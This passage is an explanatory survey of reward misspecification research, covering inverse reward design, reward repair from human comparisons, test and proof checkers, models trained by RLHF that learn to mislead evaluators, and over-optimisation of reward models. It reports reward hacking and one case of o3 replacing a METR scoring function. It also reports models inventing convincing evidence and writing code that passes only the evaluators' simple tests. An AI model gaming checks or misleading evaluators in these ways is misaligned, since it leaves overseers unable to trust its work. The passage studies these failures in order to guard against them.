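In their main example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass, and forgets that it might encounter lava. There was no lava in training, so V is the same whatever value lava has, and Alice's reward contains no information about that value. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1, and the robot's model allows an extra penalty of either 0 or 10 for crossing a square of lava. A five-step route crosses one lava square, and a nine-step detour avoids it. The robot would choose the short route if it took Alice's reward literally, with no penalty for lava. But if it plans for the worst case, the short route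 has a total penalty of 15 and the detour has 9, so it takes the detour.

The same reasoning helps when two features coincide in training. In another test, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The robot had no evidence about which sensor Alice's aim depended on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method avoided lava reliably on simple maps. It worked much less well when a classifier first assigned every square to one of the terrains Alice had thought of. The method then had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that reproduced behaviour based on the classifier's output, and also estimate the uncertainty in that sum.

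A robot that plans for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. Most importantly, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also explains, it assumes that the stated reward produces nearly optimal behaviour in training. This assumption was false in CoastRunners, where the agent found the lagoon in the same game for which the researchers had chosen its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will have to ask their designers about cases they are uncertain of.

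### Repairing a reward with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a reward that already produces bad behaviour and adds a learned correction to it. In each round, a program trains a policy on the corrected reward and records some of its runs, along with runs from a reference policy, such as one that roughly imitates human drivers. A person compares these runs in pairs and picks the better one each time. The program then adjusts the correction so that the corrected reward ranks the runs as the person did.

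Suppose a warehouse robot earns 90 points for hiding parcels, 40 for shelving them quickly and 10 for shelving them slowly. The reference policy shelves slowly, and a person prefers that to hiding. A program correcting the reward could match this preference by raising the score for slow shelving above 90, but the robot would then learn to shelve slowly. If the program instead lowers the score for hiding below 10, quick shelving scores highest, and a single comparison has corrected the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the preferred run's score and to the scores of pairs that the stated reward already ranks correctly. Without these penalties, the results were worse and less stable.

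They tested the method on four tasks with known faults in the reward:

| Task | Behaviour under the stated reward | Comparisons per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway traffic | Autonomous cars block the on-ramps | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | The agent goes to a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Glucose control | Treatment is cheap but harms the patient | 1,521 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Lockdowns stay strict when infections are low | 6,241 |

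The 361 comparisons came from pairing each of 19 runs of the trained policy with each of 19 runs of the reference policy. After two corrections, the method did much better than every alternative on three tasks. On the fourth, traffic, it matched a method that learned a reward from comparisons alone. It eventually beat the reference policy on all four tasks. The researchers simulated the comparisons from the true reward because collecting that many expert judgements would have been too expensive. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method works when real people make mistakes in their comparisons.

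Learning from comparisons alone can introduce a new exploit. In the tomato task, the true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato. One agent was trained only on 1,800 comparisons in which the run that visited more tomatoes always won. It learned a reward for entering any square with a tomato, so it stayed at one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the method compares every possible pair of runs, that the human judgements contain no errors and reflect how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour, and that the corrected reward fits every judgement. Even then, the method can stop too early. If the trained policy is mediocre but better than the reference policy, the person prefers it and the reward already ranks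 it higher, so the method makes no further correction.

A variant that explores more has a stronger guarantee if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The researchers tested the simpler version in their four main tasks. It failed in the tomato task when the starting reward was random, which suggests that the designer's reward must contain some useful information. On glucose control, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually worsened the results, so the repaired reward was still a proxy.

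### Compilers, tests and proof checkers

Software can check far more results than people can. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its programming language, a test compares a program's output with the right output for a chosen input, and a proof checker verifies that every step of a proof follows by a fixed rule. Persuasive writing doesn't affect these checks, so they don't weaken as models become more convincing. However, the model must not be able to alter the checker. In one case, o3 replaced one of METR's scoring functions.

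Each checker applies a stated condition, which may differ from the aim. Suppose someone wants a proof that a sorting program works, and writes the requirement as "no item in the output is smaller than the one before it". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. To exclude this program, the person must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A stronger model is no better at getting an invalid proof accepted, but it may be better at finding a gap in the requirement.

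Tests usually leave more gaps because they cover only some inputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a programming model on problems that had about 34 tests each, but rewarded it only for passing the two simplest. They chose this reward to imitate human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. In one example, the trained model wrote a program that passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Before this training, the model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set and its mistake was easy to find.

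### Answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues also measured whether such training makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. The programming evaluators were students who knew the language, and they had ten minutes to judge each program. Another 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, and they also saw an argument for the answer. All the evaluators earned more for correct decisions. Wen and colleagues trained two question-answering models with different reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on judgements of this task.

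| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after the training, but the models were hardly more accurate. The question-answering models had learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own few tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

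As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the likely cause was the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the time limits short, so the exact rates may not apply to current models or to patient experts. The correct answers to the reading questions themselves came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

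Inspecting a model may miss faults that arise in ordinary training, even if the method finds faults that were planted deliberately. A probe did little better than guessing when it was used to detect flawed code from Wen and colleagues' programming model, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar conflict between approval and honesty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of top-rated responses to more than 80%, an increase of 48% over the original model. On political questions, it also increased vague wording by about 9.8% and misleading use of true statements by about 4.1%.

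### Reward models as new proxies

People can't rate every output during training, so developers usually train a reward model to predict their judgements. They then train the language model to score well on these predictions, which may repeat people's mistakes and add new ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that as the language model moves away from its original version, true quality first rises, roughly with the square root of the distance, and later falls.

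The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which measures how much the probabilities of the responses have changed. Picking the highest-scoring of N responses gives a K of about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 8.0 for 8,192.

Aouad and colleagues asked how far a developer can safely go with a reward model trained on M comparisons. In a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a bell curve, they prove that

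gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is on average no more than √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. To get the most from the data without optimising too hard, a developer should let K grow only with the logarithm of M.

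They tested this with a reward model of 70 billion weights in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each smaller model, they found the number of responses that gave the best true quality. The best gain rose almost linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, even when random errors changed a third of them. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40%, and the next 40% would require about 63 billion comparisons.

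More feedback therefore helps, but with rapidly diminishing returns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern when developers retrain a reward model on fresh human feedback. Retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

An imperfect reward model need not cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores every output too high by the same amount. The model still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The danger comes from errors that favour particular kinds of output, such as long or confident answers.

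*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen with an imperfect reward for legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of a larger set of 320 questions, and from wrong to right on only four. As its answers got worse, they looked more like a lawyer's work because they were longer and had more citations and legal language.

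### Using careful judgement sparingly

The legal example also suggests a use for a small amount of careful supervision. A developer who compared the reward with accuracy on those 84 questions would have had good reason to stop training by step 45 of 476. This check would work only if the questions stayed out of the training reward, since a model that optimised them directly could learn to exploit them too.

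Checking a random sample of outputs can further reduce the amount of supervision needed. If 1% of a system's outputs are exploits, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the checkers never miss an exploit. If they accept 48% of exploits, as the programming evaluators did with wrong programs, they need about 575 checks for the same chance. But if an exploit fools every checker, no number of checks will reveal it.

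Assisted evaluation is the main proposal for that case. In the forms Wen and colleagues list, a language model divides a task into smaller parts, writes test cases, criticises an answer, or debates another model in front of a human judge. The idea is that a person can often verify a specific objection even if they could not have found it. Someone who can't read a complicated program can still run it on an input that a critic suggests and see that the output is wrong. The critic need not be trustworthy, because the person checks the evidence for each objection.

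A model's critique helps less when the person can't check the objection either, or when the critic overlooks the same faults as the model it judges. Two copies of one model may share a mistaken belief, in which case their agreement would add little. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested assisted evaluation on subtle, misleading errors, where people most need help.
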